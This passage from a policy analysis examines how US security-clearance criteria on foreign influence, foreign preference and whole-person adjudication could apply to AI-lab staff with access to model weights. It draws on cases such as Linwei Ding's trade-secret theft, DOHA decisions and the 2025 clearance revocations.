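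Copying the guideline literally would also make little sense for employees who are not American. A Canadian researcher in a London office would have "foreign" parents and friends, and could not point to deep ties to the United States. The company would have to decide which governments it fears and why, and then ask whether any of them could realistically pressure her. It would also have to avoid using family ties as a cover for national-origin discrimination, which US employment law restricts.

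Ties to the United States are a weaker safeguard than the guideline suggests, even for Americans. A career and a house protect fairly well against bribery because they give someone more to lose, but they protect less well against a threat to that person's mother. A lab that copied the mitigating condition without separating bribery from threats could put too much trust in a wealthy employee with vulnerable relatives, and too little in a recent arrival with no vulnerable relatives.

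### The arms-export test for "substantive contacts"

Private companies already use a simpler test in the arms trade, under section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules on exporting weapons and military technical data. The section, published in the eCFR as *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, applies to foreign companies, governments and international organisations that receive US defence equipment or data, not to American employers.

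Suppose a French manufacturer receives US technical data and wants to share it with an employee who also holds another nationality. The rule can exempt the company from getting separate US approval for her if the company has effective procedures to prevent the data from being diverted. It can meet this requirement if she has a security clearance from the French government, or if it screens her for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries and has her sign a non-disclosure agreement.

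Substantive contacts include:

- regular travel to a restricted country
- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals
- continued demonstrated allegiance to it
- business relationships with people from it
- a residence there
- a salary or other continuing payments from it
- any other act that indicates a risk of diversion, meaning that the data could end up with someone who should not have it

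Nationality alone does not bar anyone. But an employee who has substantive contacts with people from the most restricted countries, including China, is presumed to pose a risk of diversion unless the State Department decides otherwise. The company must keep its screening records for five years and show them to US officials on request.

*Frequently Asked Questions*, from DDTC, the office that administers the rule, says that a company should first work out for itself what counts as a substantive contact and ask the government only as a last resort. The screening is required only for employees who need the controlled material and have no clearance from the host country's government (the French government, in this example). Both features would suit an AI developer, which could screen only the small group with access to model weights.

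Just Security proposes a similar approach, in which employees who query unreleased models or run dangerous-capability tests would undergo a substantive-contacts review. Those who could move raw weights or disable safeguards would face closer scrutiny based on SEAD 4.

The contacts test is easier to apply than Guideline B because it relies mostly on facts that an employee can state and a company can record. It is also cruder, because "continuing contact with nationals" could cover a weekly call to a grandmother as well as one to an arms broker, and the rule has no list of mitigating conditions. The rule still sorts people partly by nationality, since a separate exemption in the same section frees employees who are nationals only of NATO or EU members, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland from the contacts screening.

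### A researcher with parents in China

A hypothetical researcher at a California lab has access to its model weights. She is a US citizen who grew up in China, where her retired parents still live. She calls them every week and visits once a year. She owns a house in California, has no property or income in China, and has reported every visit to the lab in advance.

Under the 1998 wording, her parents' citizenship and residence would count against her immediately. She could answer that they are not foreign agents and that nobody could exploit them to make her choose between them and the United States. The first might be easy to show, but the second would be hard for anyone whose parents live under an authoritarian government.

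She would probably be refused a clearance under SEAD 4. She is in frequent, affectionate contact with her parents, and the risk is heightened because the country involved is China. Her house, career and reporting count in her favour, but the engineer in Harvey's case also had a house, a career and a good record. If she had not yet become a citizen, she normally could not have applied.

She would fare little better under the substantive-contacts test. She has no salary, business or residence in China, but she travels there regularly and is in continuing contact with her parents, who are Chinese nationals. Because China is on the most restricted list, the rule would presume a risk of diversion. A lab that adopted the test voluntarily would need its own way to overturn that presumption, since the State Department would not rule on the case.

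She would pass a test based on the duty to protect the company's assets, because she has never stolen anything, helped a thief or broken a rule. But the test would not detect the risk that someone might threaten her parents next year.

The lab should therefore treat the pressure on her as a risk to manage rather than hold it against her. It could ask whether anyone has approached her or her parents about her work, and whether her parents depend on the state for income or medical care. It should also promise that she will not lose her job for reporting a threat. Otherwise, she would have a good reason to keep quiet when the lab most needed to know.

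It could also arrange her access so that she can run experiments on the weights but cannot copy them without a colleague's approval. Then a credible threat to her parents would not be enough to get the weights out through her alone. SEAD 4 allows a similar approach, because an adjudicator may recommend approval with an exception if specific measures can manage the risk. An AI developer can probably make more use of this than a defence agency can, because a researcher can work with a model without holding a copy of it, while an engineer on a classified project often has to learn the secret to do her job.

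These controls would not protect what she remembers about how the lab trains its models. If those methods are valuable enough, the lab may have to keep her off some projects, and it should tell her that the reason is her parents' situation, not anything she has done.

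## Foreign preference: dual citizenship, foreign service and concealment

Guideline C, on foreign preference, covers what a person has chosen to do for another country or as its citizen, whereas Guideline B covers what a foreign government might do to that person through family or property. Suppose an American engineer was born in Lyon, where her mother lives, and still has a French passport. Her mother is a matter for Guideline B, but Guideline C would apply if the engineer took a part-time post at a French ministry or hid the passport from her security officer.

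Much of Guideline C makes no sense for a company whose staff are not all American. But the part about concealment may be more useful to AI developers than anything in Guidelines A or B.

### Passports, votes and foreign jobs

The basic concern has hardly changed since 1998. Someone who acts as if she prefers another country may give it information, or make decisions that harm the United States. The conduct that counts as evidence of such a preference changed in 2017.

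| Conduct | 1998 wording | 2017 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Using a second citizenship | Disqualifying condition | A concern only with a conflict with US interests or concealment |
| Holding a foreign passport | Disqualifying condition | Disqualifying condition only if the person fails to report it when required |
| Voting in a foreign election | Disqualifying condition | Not listed |
| Accepting foreign schooling, medical care or a pension | Disqualifying condition | Not listed |
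| Serving in a foreign military | Disqualifying condition | Disqualifying condition |
| Using foreign citizenship to protect business interests abroad | Disqualifying condition | Disqualifying condition only if it breaks US law |

Under the Security Executive Agent's 2017 text, holding or acquiring a second citizenship can count against someone only if there is objective evidence that it conflicts with US interests or that the person tried to hide it. Confusingly, the list of disqualifying conditions still begins with applying for another citizenship, but an adjudicator presumably needs evidence of conflict or concealment before giving an application much weight.

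The change mattered most to people with foreign passports. In August 2000, a Defense Department policy known as the Money Memorandum required officials to refuse or revoke a clearance unless the person surrendered any foreign passport or got US approval to use it. The 2005 guidelines adopted the policy and disqualified Americans for exercising any right of a foreign citizenship. Henderson (2019) points out that a Canadian passport was as much of a problem as any other. DOHA had 11 cases involving dual citizenship in 1998 and 272 in 2008. In 2018, the year after the new text took effect, it had 41 cases about foreign preference.

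The old policy could be harsh. Brazil, Colombia and Israel require their citizens to enter and leave on that country's passport, as Sean Bigley explained on ClearanceJobs in 2017, so a clearance holder who had given one up might be unable to visit a sick parent. The policy may also have harmed security. Intelligence agencies had long argued that cancelling a passport draws a foreign government's attention to someone with access to secrets. In 2008 they had already relaxed the rule for their own most sensitive material, which made it easier for a dual citizen to get access to that material than to less sensitive secrets.

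Since June 2017, clearance holders have been able to keep a foreign passport if they report it and use their US passport to enter and leave the United States. Bigley warned that heavy use of the foreign passport could still suggest a foreign preference, especially if the person also voted in foreign elections or the country was high-risk.

The 2017 text is stricter about other conduct. In an article for ClearanceJobs, Henderson notes that a job with a foreign government or military can be mitigated only if US law or the agency head allowed it. He finds no mitigating condition for someone who declares an intention to give up US citizenship.

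Henderson also thinks "preference" is the wrong word. A mitigating condition added in 2017 excuses a foreign preference if the country poses a low security risk. Taken literally, this condition would let an applicant prefer Canada to the United States and still get a clearance. Henderson doubts any agency would allow this, because someone who really preferred Canada would be tempted to pass on a secret that Canada badly needed. He suggests "foreign involvement" instead.

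His suggestion would suit a company even better than the government, because an employee can report involvement and an employer can sometimes check it. Preference is a feeling that an adjudicator has to infer from things like votes and passports, and dual citizenship doesn't settle whether someone is less attached to the United States.

### A guideline for US citizens

Guideline C refers to "a U.S. citizen" because nearly everyone judged under it is one. The 1995 executive order that called for common guidelines also restricted clearances to citizens, with a narrow exception for foreigners who have special expertise. If an agency has compelling reasons, it can give such a person limited access to classified information for a particular project or contract. She may see only what the United States would release to her country, and investigators must be able to check the previous ten years of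 her life. Defence contractors call this a limited access authorization, and it does not cover Top Secret material.

A lab could copy the practice of granting access for a single project, but not the limit based on the person's country. That limit works for the government because it already decides which secrets to share with which allies. A lab that keeps its model weights secret does not want to release them to any government, so the same limit would bar every foreign employee from access to the weights.

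The rest of Guideline C works no better for them. For example, a South Korean researcher might work at a California lab on a visa. The lab has known his nationality since it hired him. He votes in Korean elections and did his compulsory military service before he moved. He has no US passport, so every time he enters the US he meets the disqualifying condition of failing to use one. His military service could be excused if it came before he became a US citizen, but he is not a citizen. He could offer to renounce his Korean citizenship, but renouncing it would leave him stateless.

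His best defence would be that South Korea poses a low risk, which has nothing to do with his own conduct. The guideline, applied literally, would count against almost all of the lab's foreign employees. He would pass if the lab kept only the test of concealment, because he has hidden nothing.

Some lawful duties are harder to dismiss than voting or past military service. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. A Chinese researcher who is open about her citizenship did not choose that duty and has not concealed it, and signing a company form would not release her from it. Her situation is closer to the problem of pressure under Guideline B, and the same controls on copying the weights would help. The lab can also ask all employees to report any government request for company information. Whether it may also restrict her access because of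 her citizenship depends on employment and export law.

### What employees should disclose

The useful part of Guideline C deals with hidden ties. It overlaps with Guideline L, on outside activities, and Guideline E, which covers breaking a written commitment to an employer and releasing a company's confidential information.

A lab could combine these into one rule for employees who have access to model weights, unreleased models or valuable training methods. The concern would be that someone who secretly works for another party may owe it information, and that the lab cannot manage a conflict it does not know about. Employees would have to report:

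- any work, paid or unpaid, for a government or a company it controls
- any role or ownership stake in a private company that develops AI or AI chips, apart from ordinary shareholdings in listed companies
- any application to a government talent programme
- any pay, research money or promised shares from these sources
- any promise to give them information, start a company or move research to another country

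Talent programmes are schemes that governments use to attract skilled people, often their own citizens working abroad. US prosecutors say China's programmes offer salaries, research funds and laboratory space to people who bring back knowledge from abroad. Joining one is often legal, and many people join for a good job near their families. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars members of programmes it defines as "malign" from federally funded research projects, but the ban does not cover research that a company funds itself.

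The rule applies to employees of every nationality and to companies in every country. An American who runs an AI start-up in San Francisco would have to report it, just as a Chinese colleague would have to report one in Shanghai. The security team could still treat a tie to a hostile government as more serious. Employees would not have to report passports, votes, taxes, state pensions, past compulsory service or job interviews.

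Disclosing a tie should not automatically count against anyone. The lab might approve the tie, ask the employee to end it, or move her to other work. The disqualifying conditions would be hiding a tie, lying about it, or keeping it after the lab had refused approval. The main mitigating condition could come from Guideline E, which covers people who promptly correct an omission before anyone confronts them.

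Managers might use these reports to find out who is planning to leave. The lab should therefore let only the security team see them and say in writing what the team may use them for.

### Linwei Ding's two companies

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer charged in 2024, is a good test of such a rule because he hid his work with two Chinese companies. Google hired Ding, a Chinese national, in 2019 to work on software for its AI data centres. His contract forbade outside work directly related to Google's business.

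The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) gives the prosecution's account of what he did. On May 21, 2022 he began copying internal documents into the notes application on his work laptop. He turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Prosecutors eventually counted more than 1,000 files, about twice as many as in the original charges. They also set out what else he was doing:

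- **June 2022:** Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, offered to make him its chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares.
- **October 2022 to March 2023:** He stayed in China and took part in meetings to raise money for Rongshu.
- **May 2023:** By the end of the month he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, and was its chief executive.
- **November 24, 2023:** He presented Zhisuan to investors at a conference in Beijing.
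- **December 2, 2023:** He uploaded more files while in China, and Google detected it.
- **December 8, 2023:** He told a Google investigator that he only wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything.
- **December 26, 2023:** He resigned.
- **December 29, 2023:** Google learned of the Beijing presentation, cut off his access, searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads.

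On three days in December, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office to make it look as if he was there.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. For espionage, prosecutors had to prove that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. Judge Vince Chhabria found the evidence of this insufficient in August and acquitted him of the espionage counts, but let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Chhabria had raised one difficulty at an earlier hearing, saying it was very hard to infer what Ding intended in April 2023 from what he did that September or October, as Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reported.

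On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). The Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026), and Ding is appealing his theft conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

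A test of foreign preference would have been a poor way to assess Ding, who may simply have wanted to be rich. In 2025 Chhabria had already called it "dubious" that Ding was trying to benefit China rather than himself, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Prosecutors could point to a talent-programme application in which Ding promised to help China reach an international level in computing power, but applicants to a government programme have an obvious reason to make such promises.

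Screening by citizenship would not have helped much either, because it would have flagged every other Chinese engineer at Google along with Ding. A rule that required only American citizenship would have cleared Chenguang Gong, a dual citizen of the United States and China. Gong received 46 months in prison for stealing technology developed to detect missile launches, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Central District of California.

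Ding's actions were better warning signs. Google logged file transfers, so it had some record of his activity from 2022, though he had disguised the files. His five months in China would have been a natural time to ask about outside work. His Beijing presentation was hardly secret, but Google took five weeks to find out about it. According to The Wire China, a slide behind him described him as one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build such large computing systems.

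Google may have missed its biggest chance on December 8. It had caught Ding uploading files, but it apparently did not find his earlier uploads until it learned about his company three weeks later. In the meantime, he downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his own computer, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

A duty to disclose would probably not have made Ding honest, since he had already broken his contract and he misled the investigator who questioned him. The uploads also began about three weeks before the earliest job emails in the indictment, so even a truthful report about Rongshu would have come too late to prevent the first uploads, though it might have prevented many of those that followed over the next 11 months.

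The more realistic benefit is that Google would have had a specific question to ask. If it had required a signed answer about outside work every year, Ding would have had to admit his role or lie about it in writing. The investigator could have asked him the same question on December 8 and looked for signs of another company. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* reported that Ding's lawyer told the jury that being a bad employee "is not a crime". Google would not have needed proof of a crime to cut off his access, and a false answer would have justified doing so at once, even without evidence that he had stolen anything or meant to help a government.

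Google would also have had to decide whom to ask. Prosecutors said it restricted the trade secrets to employees who needed them for their work. The defence said more than 160,000 employees could open many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). If the defence was right, questioning a small group of trusted engineers would not have covered everyone with access unless Google had first restricted access to the documents.

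## How the whole person is weighed and the decision reviewed

Guidelines A, B and C cover which facts about a person matter, but not how to weigh them against the rest of the file or how the person can challenge a bad decision. Adjudicators weigh the facts using nine factors and a rule about doubt. People can challenge decisions through hearings and appeals, which contractors' employees have largely because of a 1959 Supreme Court case. A company could copy the factors quickly, but setting up hearings and appeals would take much more work.

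### Nine factors and what they do to a fact

SEAD 4 lists nine factors for judging a person's conduct. If an engineer at a defence contractor emailed a restricted drawing to her personal account, that would raise a concern under Guideline K, which covers handling protected information. Each factor could make the concern more or less serious.

| Factor | Less serious if | More serious if |
|---|---|---|
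| Nature, extent and seriousness | It was one drawing of a minor part | It was a full set of designs |
| Circumstances, including whether she knew what she was doing | Nobody had marked the drawing as restricted | She removed the marking first |
| Frequency and recency | She did it once, six years ago | She did it every month until last spring |
| Age and maturity at the time | She was a 20-year-old intern | She was managing a team |
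| Whether she acted voluntarily | Her supervisor told her to | A colleague warned her not to |
| Rehabilitation or other permanent change | She took extra training and has followed the rules since | She still thinks the rule is silly |
| Motivation | She wanted to finish her work at home | She wanted to show it to another employer |
| Potential for pressure | Her security officer already knows | Someone is threatening to report her |
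| Likelihood of recurrence | She no longer handles drawings | She has the same job and the same deadlines |

The guidelines don't weight or rank the factors. The Security Executive Agent asks for an overall common-sense judgment, and no set amount of debt or number of foreign relatives leads to refusal. This leaves room for unusual cases, but it also means that two careful people can read the same file and disagree. DOHA's Appeal Board disagreed with the judges who had cleared the young man with parents in Taiwan and the man with a Chinese-born wife, and reversed both decisions.

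The factors suit foreign ties much less well, because most of them assess conduct. If an applicant's mother lives in Shanghai, there is no motive or rehabilitation to assess. The potential for pressure is usually the only factor of much relevance, and it counts against the applicant.

The government also evaluates the whole person in decisions that have nothing to do with secrets. According to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *The Adjudicative Process*, adjudicators do this when they decide whether someone is suitable for a civilian government job or fit to work in child care.

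### How doubt tilts the decision

Adjudicators weigh nine factors to reach a balanced judgment, but the rules around those factors favour refusal. The main rule is that any doubt counts against the applicant.

The two sides at a DOHA hearing also have different burdens of proof. Harvey (2026), in *ISCR Case No. 25-00962*, explains that the government needs only "substantial evidence" for its allegations, which can be less than proof that they are probably true. The applicant must then persuade the judge that granting the clearance is clearly safe. The Supreme Court has said that these decisions "should err, if they must, on the side of denials". An evenly balanced case therefore ends in refusal, though it would end in acquittal at a criminal trial.

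Two further rules in SEAD 4 make refusal easier. Concerns too small to justify refusal separately can do so together if they form a recent or recurring pattern of poor judgment. An agency may also stop investigating once it has reliable and serious evidence against someone, so it may never collect the evidence in that person's favour.

Other rules protect applicants. The government may not discriminate by race, religion or national origin, hold mental health counselling alone against someone, or refuse a clearance solely because of a polygraph examiner's technical reading.

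The usual defence of the tilt toward refusal is that a wrong approval can lose a secret for good, while a wrong refusal harms one person who had no right to a clearance. That may be fair for military secrets, but it depends on treating the loss of a good employee as minor. None of the nine factors covers how useful the applicant would be.

### Warnings, conditions and waivers

If a concern is too minor for refusal, an adjudicator may approve the applicant with a warning that he could lose the clearance after another incident.

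An agency can approve someone despite a more serious concern only by making an exception. One kind is a condition, such as letting a man with large debts keep his clearance as long as he sends in proof of his repayments.

Another kind is a waiver, which allows approval despite information that would normally rule it out. An agency may grant one only if the benefit of the person's access clearly outweighs the concern, so here it can openly consider how useful the applicant is.

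Agencies can also waive some of the bars set by Congress, such as the one on access to the most sensitive programmes for people who have served a year or more in prison. Each agency must record the number and type of these waivers and the reasons for them, and report them to the Security Executive Agent every year. Exceptions of every kind are entered in a government database along with the decision. A company has no such duty to record the exceptions it makes to its own rules for a valuable employee.

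### An engineer with parents-in-law in Russia

Harvey's decision of June 26, 2026 concerned a 58-year-old electrical engineer at a defence contractor. He was born in Uzbekistan, earned a degree in Russia and lived in Israel for 16 years. He moved to the United States in 2008 and became a citizen in 2020. He, his wife and their two adult sons are all citizens of the United States, Israel and Russia.

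He applied in May 2024. In October 2025 the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency sent him a statement of reasons, a written list of the facts the government holds against an applicant. It contained seven allegations under Guideline B, about relatives and friends in Israel and Russia, and four under Guideline C. He replied within two weeks, admitting the family ties and denying most of the rest. The hearing took place by video in April 2026, and he had no lawyer.

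On foreign preference, the government alleged that he and his wife were expecting pensions worth about $700,000 from the Israeli government. He explained that these were private retirement accounts, funded by the couple's pay and matching payments from their employers. The government also alleged that he had left the United States on his Israeli passport in 2023. He denied it, and Harvey believed him. He had served in the Israeli army reserve, on a rescue team and as a guard, but that ended 14 years before he became an American. Harvey found all these concerns mitigated.

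His ties to Israel did not stop him either, though he spoke to his parents and sister there every week. Harvey reasoned that Israel would not damage its relationship with the United States by coercing him, especially as the two countries had been fighting Iran together since March. The government's lawyer disagreed, writing that the United States lacks many true "friends" abroad and that a shared interest with Israel did not reduce the risk.

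The remaining country was Russia, which the engineer had not visited since 2007. He contacted two friends there only three or four times a year, which Harvey considered too little to matter. But his wife's parents lived there and relied mainly on a Russian state pension connected with national security work. She spoke to her father about once a week, though she was somewhat estranged from her mother. Harvey concluded that the Russian government could stop the pension to put pressure on the couple.

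In his favor, the engineer could point to 18 years in the United States, a family of US citizens and about $900,000 in American savings and investments. Harvey called these ties strong, but not strong enough to meet the heavy burden that relatives in Russia create. He listed the nine whole-person factors, went over the engineer's age, education and family again, and returned to the conduct of the Russian state. He refused the clearance, although nobody had alleged that the engineer would choose to help Russia.

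The hearing was worth having even though the engineer lost, because it cleared up a mistake about $700,000 in supposed foreign government money that might otherwise have stayed on his record. But it could not change where his parents-in-law lived or who paid their pension, and those facts decided the case. Harvey accepted the engineer's weekly calls to Israel but not his wife's weekly calls to Russia. Someone who finds that unfair can at least follow Harvey's reasoning, because he had to explain it in writing.

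### Where the right to a hearing comes from

William Greene was an aeronautical engineer and an executive at a defence contractor. In 1953 the government withdrew his clearance over alleged Communist associations, relying on statements from people he never had a chance to question. He lost his job and could not find another in his field.

In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court ruled for Greene, holding that neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorised the Defense Department to take away a person's livelihood without letting him confront his accusers. The Court did not decide whether the Constitution would allow such a system if either authorised it.

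President Eisenhower responded in February 1960 with Executive Order 10865, which is still the basis for DOHA's hearings for contractors' employees. It gives the employees written reasons, time to reply, a personal appearance, the right to bring a lawyer and an opportunity to cross-examine witnesses. There are exceptions, including one for some confidential informants.

In 1995 President Clinton's Executive Order 12968 set minimum rights for everyone the government refuses a clearance, including civil servants. They are entitled to a written explanation and, on request, the documents behind it, as far as national security and other law permit. They can reply, appear in person and appeal to a panel of at least three people, two of whom must come from outside the security field. The requirement for outside members is well worth copying, because people who work in security may come to see every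 doubt as a reason to refuse.

Presidents created most of these protections by order, so a later president can weaken them. SEAD 4 states that it gives no one a legally enforceable right to review.

### What courts will not review

*Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) set the main limit on challenges to clearance decisions. The Navy refused Egan a clearance because of his criminal record and upheld the refusal after giving him a chance to respond. He then lost his job at a naval facility. The question was whether the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, could decide that the Navy had judged him wrongly.

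In Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review the merits of a decision to deny a security clearance. A clearance decision is a prediction of what someone might do under pressure, and the Court held that outsiders without the relevant expertise could not sensibly second-guess it. The board could still check whether the job needed a clearance, whether the Navy had in fact refused one, and whether the Navy had followed the required procedures.

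Lower courts have applied this limit even to claims under the Constitution. In *Jason Lee v. Merrick Garland* (2024), the federal appeals court in Washington considered the case of an FBI employee who lost his clearance after failing three polygraph tests. Lee claimed that the real reasons were his race, his national origin and things he had said. The court held that *Egan* prevented it from considering these claims.

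Courts can still examine how an agency reached its decision. In 1993 the same appeals court allowed employees to challenge questions on a clearance form as a breach of their privacy and of their right not to incriminate themselves. In 2012 it allowed a claim that an FBI employee had knowingly passed false information to the security staff. The distinction between the process and the decision itself is reasonable in principle, but it mostly protects employees from officials who are careless about procedure. An official who follows every step and gives a plausible security reason is very hard to challenge, whatever their real motive.

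### The clearances revoked in 2025

On March 22, 2025, President Trump ordered every agency to revoke any active clearances held by a list of people. According to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2026), the list included Joe Biden, Kamala Harris, Hillary Clinton, Liz Cheney and Letitia James, the attorney general of New York. It also included Mark Zaid, a Washington lawyer who represents government whistleblowers and had held a clearance for more than 20 years.

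The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia set out the facts of Zaid's case in *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025). In 2019 Zaid represented the intelligence officer whose complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. Trump called Zaid a "sleazeball" and later suggested that he should be sued, perhaps for treason. In February 2025 Zaid sued the government on behalf of FBI employees who had investigated the attack on the Capitol. Four days later a news report said that Trump planned to take away Zaid's clearance.

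The government revoked Zaid's clearance without having an adjudicator apply the guidelines to him, and it gave him no statement of reasons or hearing. The Director of National Intelligence, whose office issues the guidelines, announced the revocation on social media and later agreed in an interview that the recent revocations had been "fun".

On December 23, 2025, Judge Amir Ali barred the government from applying the order to Zaid while his case continued. Ali accepted that a court could not review a security judgment about Zaid, but found that nobody had made one. He held that Zaid was likely to prove that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing him for representing its critics, and had denied him a fair procedure. Foretek (2026) reported in *DOJ To Appeal Reinstatement Of Clearance For Mark Zaid* that the government restored the clearance while it appealed, but left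 open the possibility that agencies would revoke it again for new reasons.

Trump had also suspended clearances at law firms whose work he disliked. Four district courts blocked those orders and restored the clearances, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). The appeals court in Washington heard the government's appeals in the law-firm cases and in Zaid's case on May 14, 2026. The firms' lawyer argued that the president had sidestepped the careful analysis the executive branch normally does (Bloomberg Government, *Trump's Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges*, 2026).

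Curriden (2026) reports in *DOJ, Four Law Firms Clash at D.C. Court of Appeals* that the government argued courts could not review such orders even if they targeted all Catholics or all Asians. Law360's *Mark Zaid v. Executive Office of the President, et al* reports that the government took the same position on a clearance revoked because someone refused to pay a $1 million bribe. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Makes Little Headway in Push to Revive Trump Law Firm Orders* predicted a ruling within weeks, but the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* still listed Zaid's case as ongoing in late July.

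Zaid's case shows that public authority does not always keep political opinion out of clearance decisions. The guidelines, hearings and appeals all existed in March 2025, but the president bypassed them with one memorandum. Zaid got help from a judge whom the president could not overrule. That help may be limited, because *Egan* would make a refusal much harder to challenge if an agency now took Zaid through the ordinary process and refused him for a stated security reason.

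### What a company would have to build

A lab could adopt the nine factors almost word for word. They would work well for cases of misconduct, such as that of the employee who helped a friend copy confidential files. But nobody would be obliged to use them unless the lab itself required it.

Written reasons would be the easiest protection for a lab to provide but also the easiest to avoid, because access is often just a computer setting that a manager can change without anyone regarding the change as a decision. An employee may learn that she is under suspicion only when she cannot open a folder. The lab would therefore have to say which changes count as decisions. A reasonable rule would cover any loss of access to model weights or unreleased models caused by doubts about a person rather than a change in her work. Security staff might have to withhold details during an investigation, as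 the government does, but they could give the reasons once it was over.

An independent judge is harder to find. Harvey is not fully independent, since he and the agency that brought the case both belong to the Defense Department. But he did not need the engineer for a project and had not investigated him. At a lab, the head of research may need the employee badly, and the head of security will take the blame if she steals something. A review panel with members from neither team would be better placed to judge than either of them, particularly if it followed the 1995 order by taking most of its members from outside security.

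Published precedent would be the hardest part to copy. DOHA omits names and some personal details from its decisions, and it has enough cases that few readers could identify the engineer. If a lab with five cases a year published them, colleagues would guess who was involved. The lab could instead publish the rules it had drawn from those cases, for example that weekly calls to parents abroad do not reduce anyone's access unless there is evidence of pressure. It should also review those rules periodically so that they do not become rigid, as DOHA's "very heavy burden" has.

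An appeal is useful only if the person who hears it can overrule the person who made the decision. This matters most when a chief executive personally orders that a critic lose access. The First Amendment would not help the critic, and a judge like Ali would ask whether the company had skipped its own process only if a law or contract gave the critic a claim. The company could give a board committee the final say and promise in writing that no executive may bypass the procedure. A chief executive who controls the board could still break that promise, but it would be harder to hide.

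### When the decision-maker pays for a refusal

The rule on doubt works differently in a company because the company itself loses something when it refuses someone access. When Harvey turned down the engineer, the contractor could not use him on classified work, but the Defense Department lost very little. Agencies that judge their own staff lose something too, but an adjudicator is rarely held responsible for a late project.

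Suppose a lab believes that a leading researcher would resign if she lost access to the model weights, that her departure would cost $30 million in delays, and that a theft of the weights would cost $3 billion. If the lab only wanted to minimise its expected losses, it should remove her access when the chance that she would cause a theft is above 1 percent, because 1 percent of $3 billion is $30 million.

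Nobody can estimate the chance that closely. The security team might put it between 0.1 and 2 percent. The expected loss from leaving her access alone would then be between $3 million and $60 million, which would not settle the matter. Under the government's rule, that doubt would count against her and she would lose access. The lab's managers would probably let her keep it, because the $30 million is much clearer to them than the theft.

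Suppose a junior engineer has the same access and raises the same doubt, but would cost only $300,000 to replace. The lab should remove his access if the chance is above 0.01 percent, and even the lowest estimate is ten times that. The engineer therefore loses his access while the leading researcher keeps hers, although the evidence against them is identical. A lab that said it resolved doubt in favour of security would in practice do so mainly when the person was easy to replace. The leading researcher may be the greater danger, because she remembers more about how the models work.

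The lab's figures may also be too low from the public's point of view, because if a foreign government stole the weights and used them for cyberattacks, much of the damage would fall on people outside the company. If the total cost were $30 billion, the threshold for the leading researcher would fall from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the bottom of the security team's range. The potential damage to outsiders is the best argument for a strict rule on doubt at a lab, and it is also a reason not to let the lab decide alone.

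The company can make the choice less painful by limiting what a person loses when it refuses a permission. The leading researcher might not resign if she lost only the ability to copy the weights and kept her pay, her team and her experiments. The company could then act on its doubt by withholding that one permission without ending her career there, and it could give the junior engineer the same arrangement.

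If the lab still leaves her access unchanged because she is too valuable to lose, it should record the decision as a waiver. Someone outside her team should sign a note stating the doubt, the benefit that outweighs it and any extra controls. The review panel could then ask for that note when the junior engineer appeals.

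## Whether the criteria predict betrayal

Harvey refused the engineer with parents-in-law in Russia because the Russian government could stop their pension. His decision depends on the assumption that such relatives make an engineer more likely to give up secrets. An AI developer that takes people off projects for the same reason should know how well the evidence supports that assumption. A 2009 review for the US government found almost no direct evidence for it.

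### A review with little to review

The consulting firm EASI Consult (2009) reviewed the social science behind Guidelines A, B, C and L for the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which released the paper in 2016 after a freedom of information request. The firm assessed the 2005 wording, which was stricter about holding foreign passports and voting in foreign elections, but the reasoning behind Guidelines A and B has changed little since.

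The ideal study would record what adjudicators knew about thousands of people when granting their clearances, follow those people for years, and compare how many with and without each warning sign betrayed secrets. The reviewers found no such study for any of the four guidelines, so they relied mostly on research into other misbehaviour, including cheating by students, speeding, heavy drinking and white-collar crime.

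Much of their analysis of Guideline A uses the theory of planned behaviour, set out by the psychologist Icek Ajzen in 1991, which holds that people generally do what they intend to do, if they can. Their intention depends on their own attitude to the act, what they think people important to them expect, and whether they believe they can do it. In one study of students, the intention to behave dishonestly had a correlation of 0.52 with doing so, where 1 would be a perfect match. Past behaviour usually improved the predictions only a little, unless it had become a habit or nothing in the person's life had changed.

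Guideline A relies heavily on past behaviour. The reviewers advised adjudicators to also ask what a person had intended at the time and whose approval mattered to them. This seems sensible, but a student copying an essay is very different from an engineer copying a missile design. The reviewers themselves acknowledged that cheating and speeding are not close equivalents of spying, because they do not take place inside an organisation.

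EASI Consult concluded that the case for Guideline A rests more on policy than on evidence. The policy argument is that a government may refuse its secrets to someone who helped saboteurs without proving that he would do it again. That argument is persuasive for a person's own acts but weaker for association and sympathy, where the government is making a prediction. The reviewers found no research on whether sympathisers go on to betray anything.

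They also warned against reading too much into a clean record. Workplace studies suggest that harmful and helpful behaviour have partly different causes, so an employee who has never done anything disloyal is not necessarily reliable. A lab that finds nothing against a new engineer under Guideline A still doesn't know whether she would report a stranger who asked her for code.

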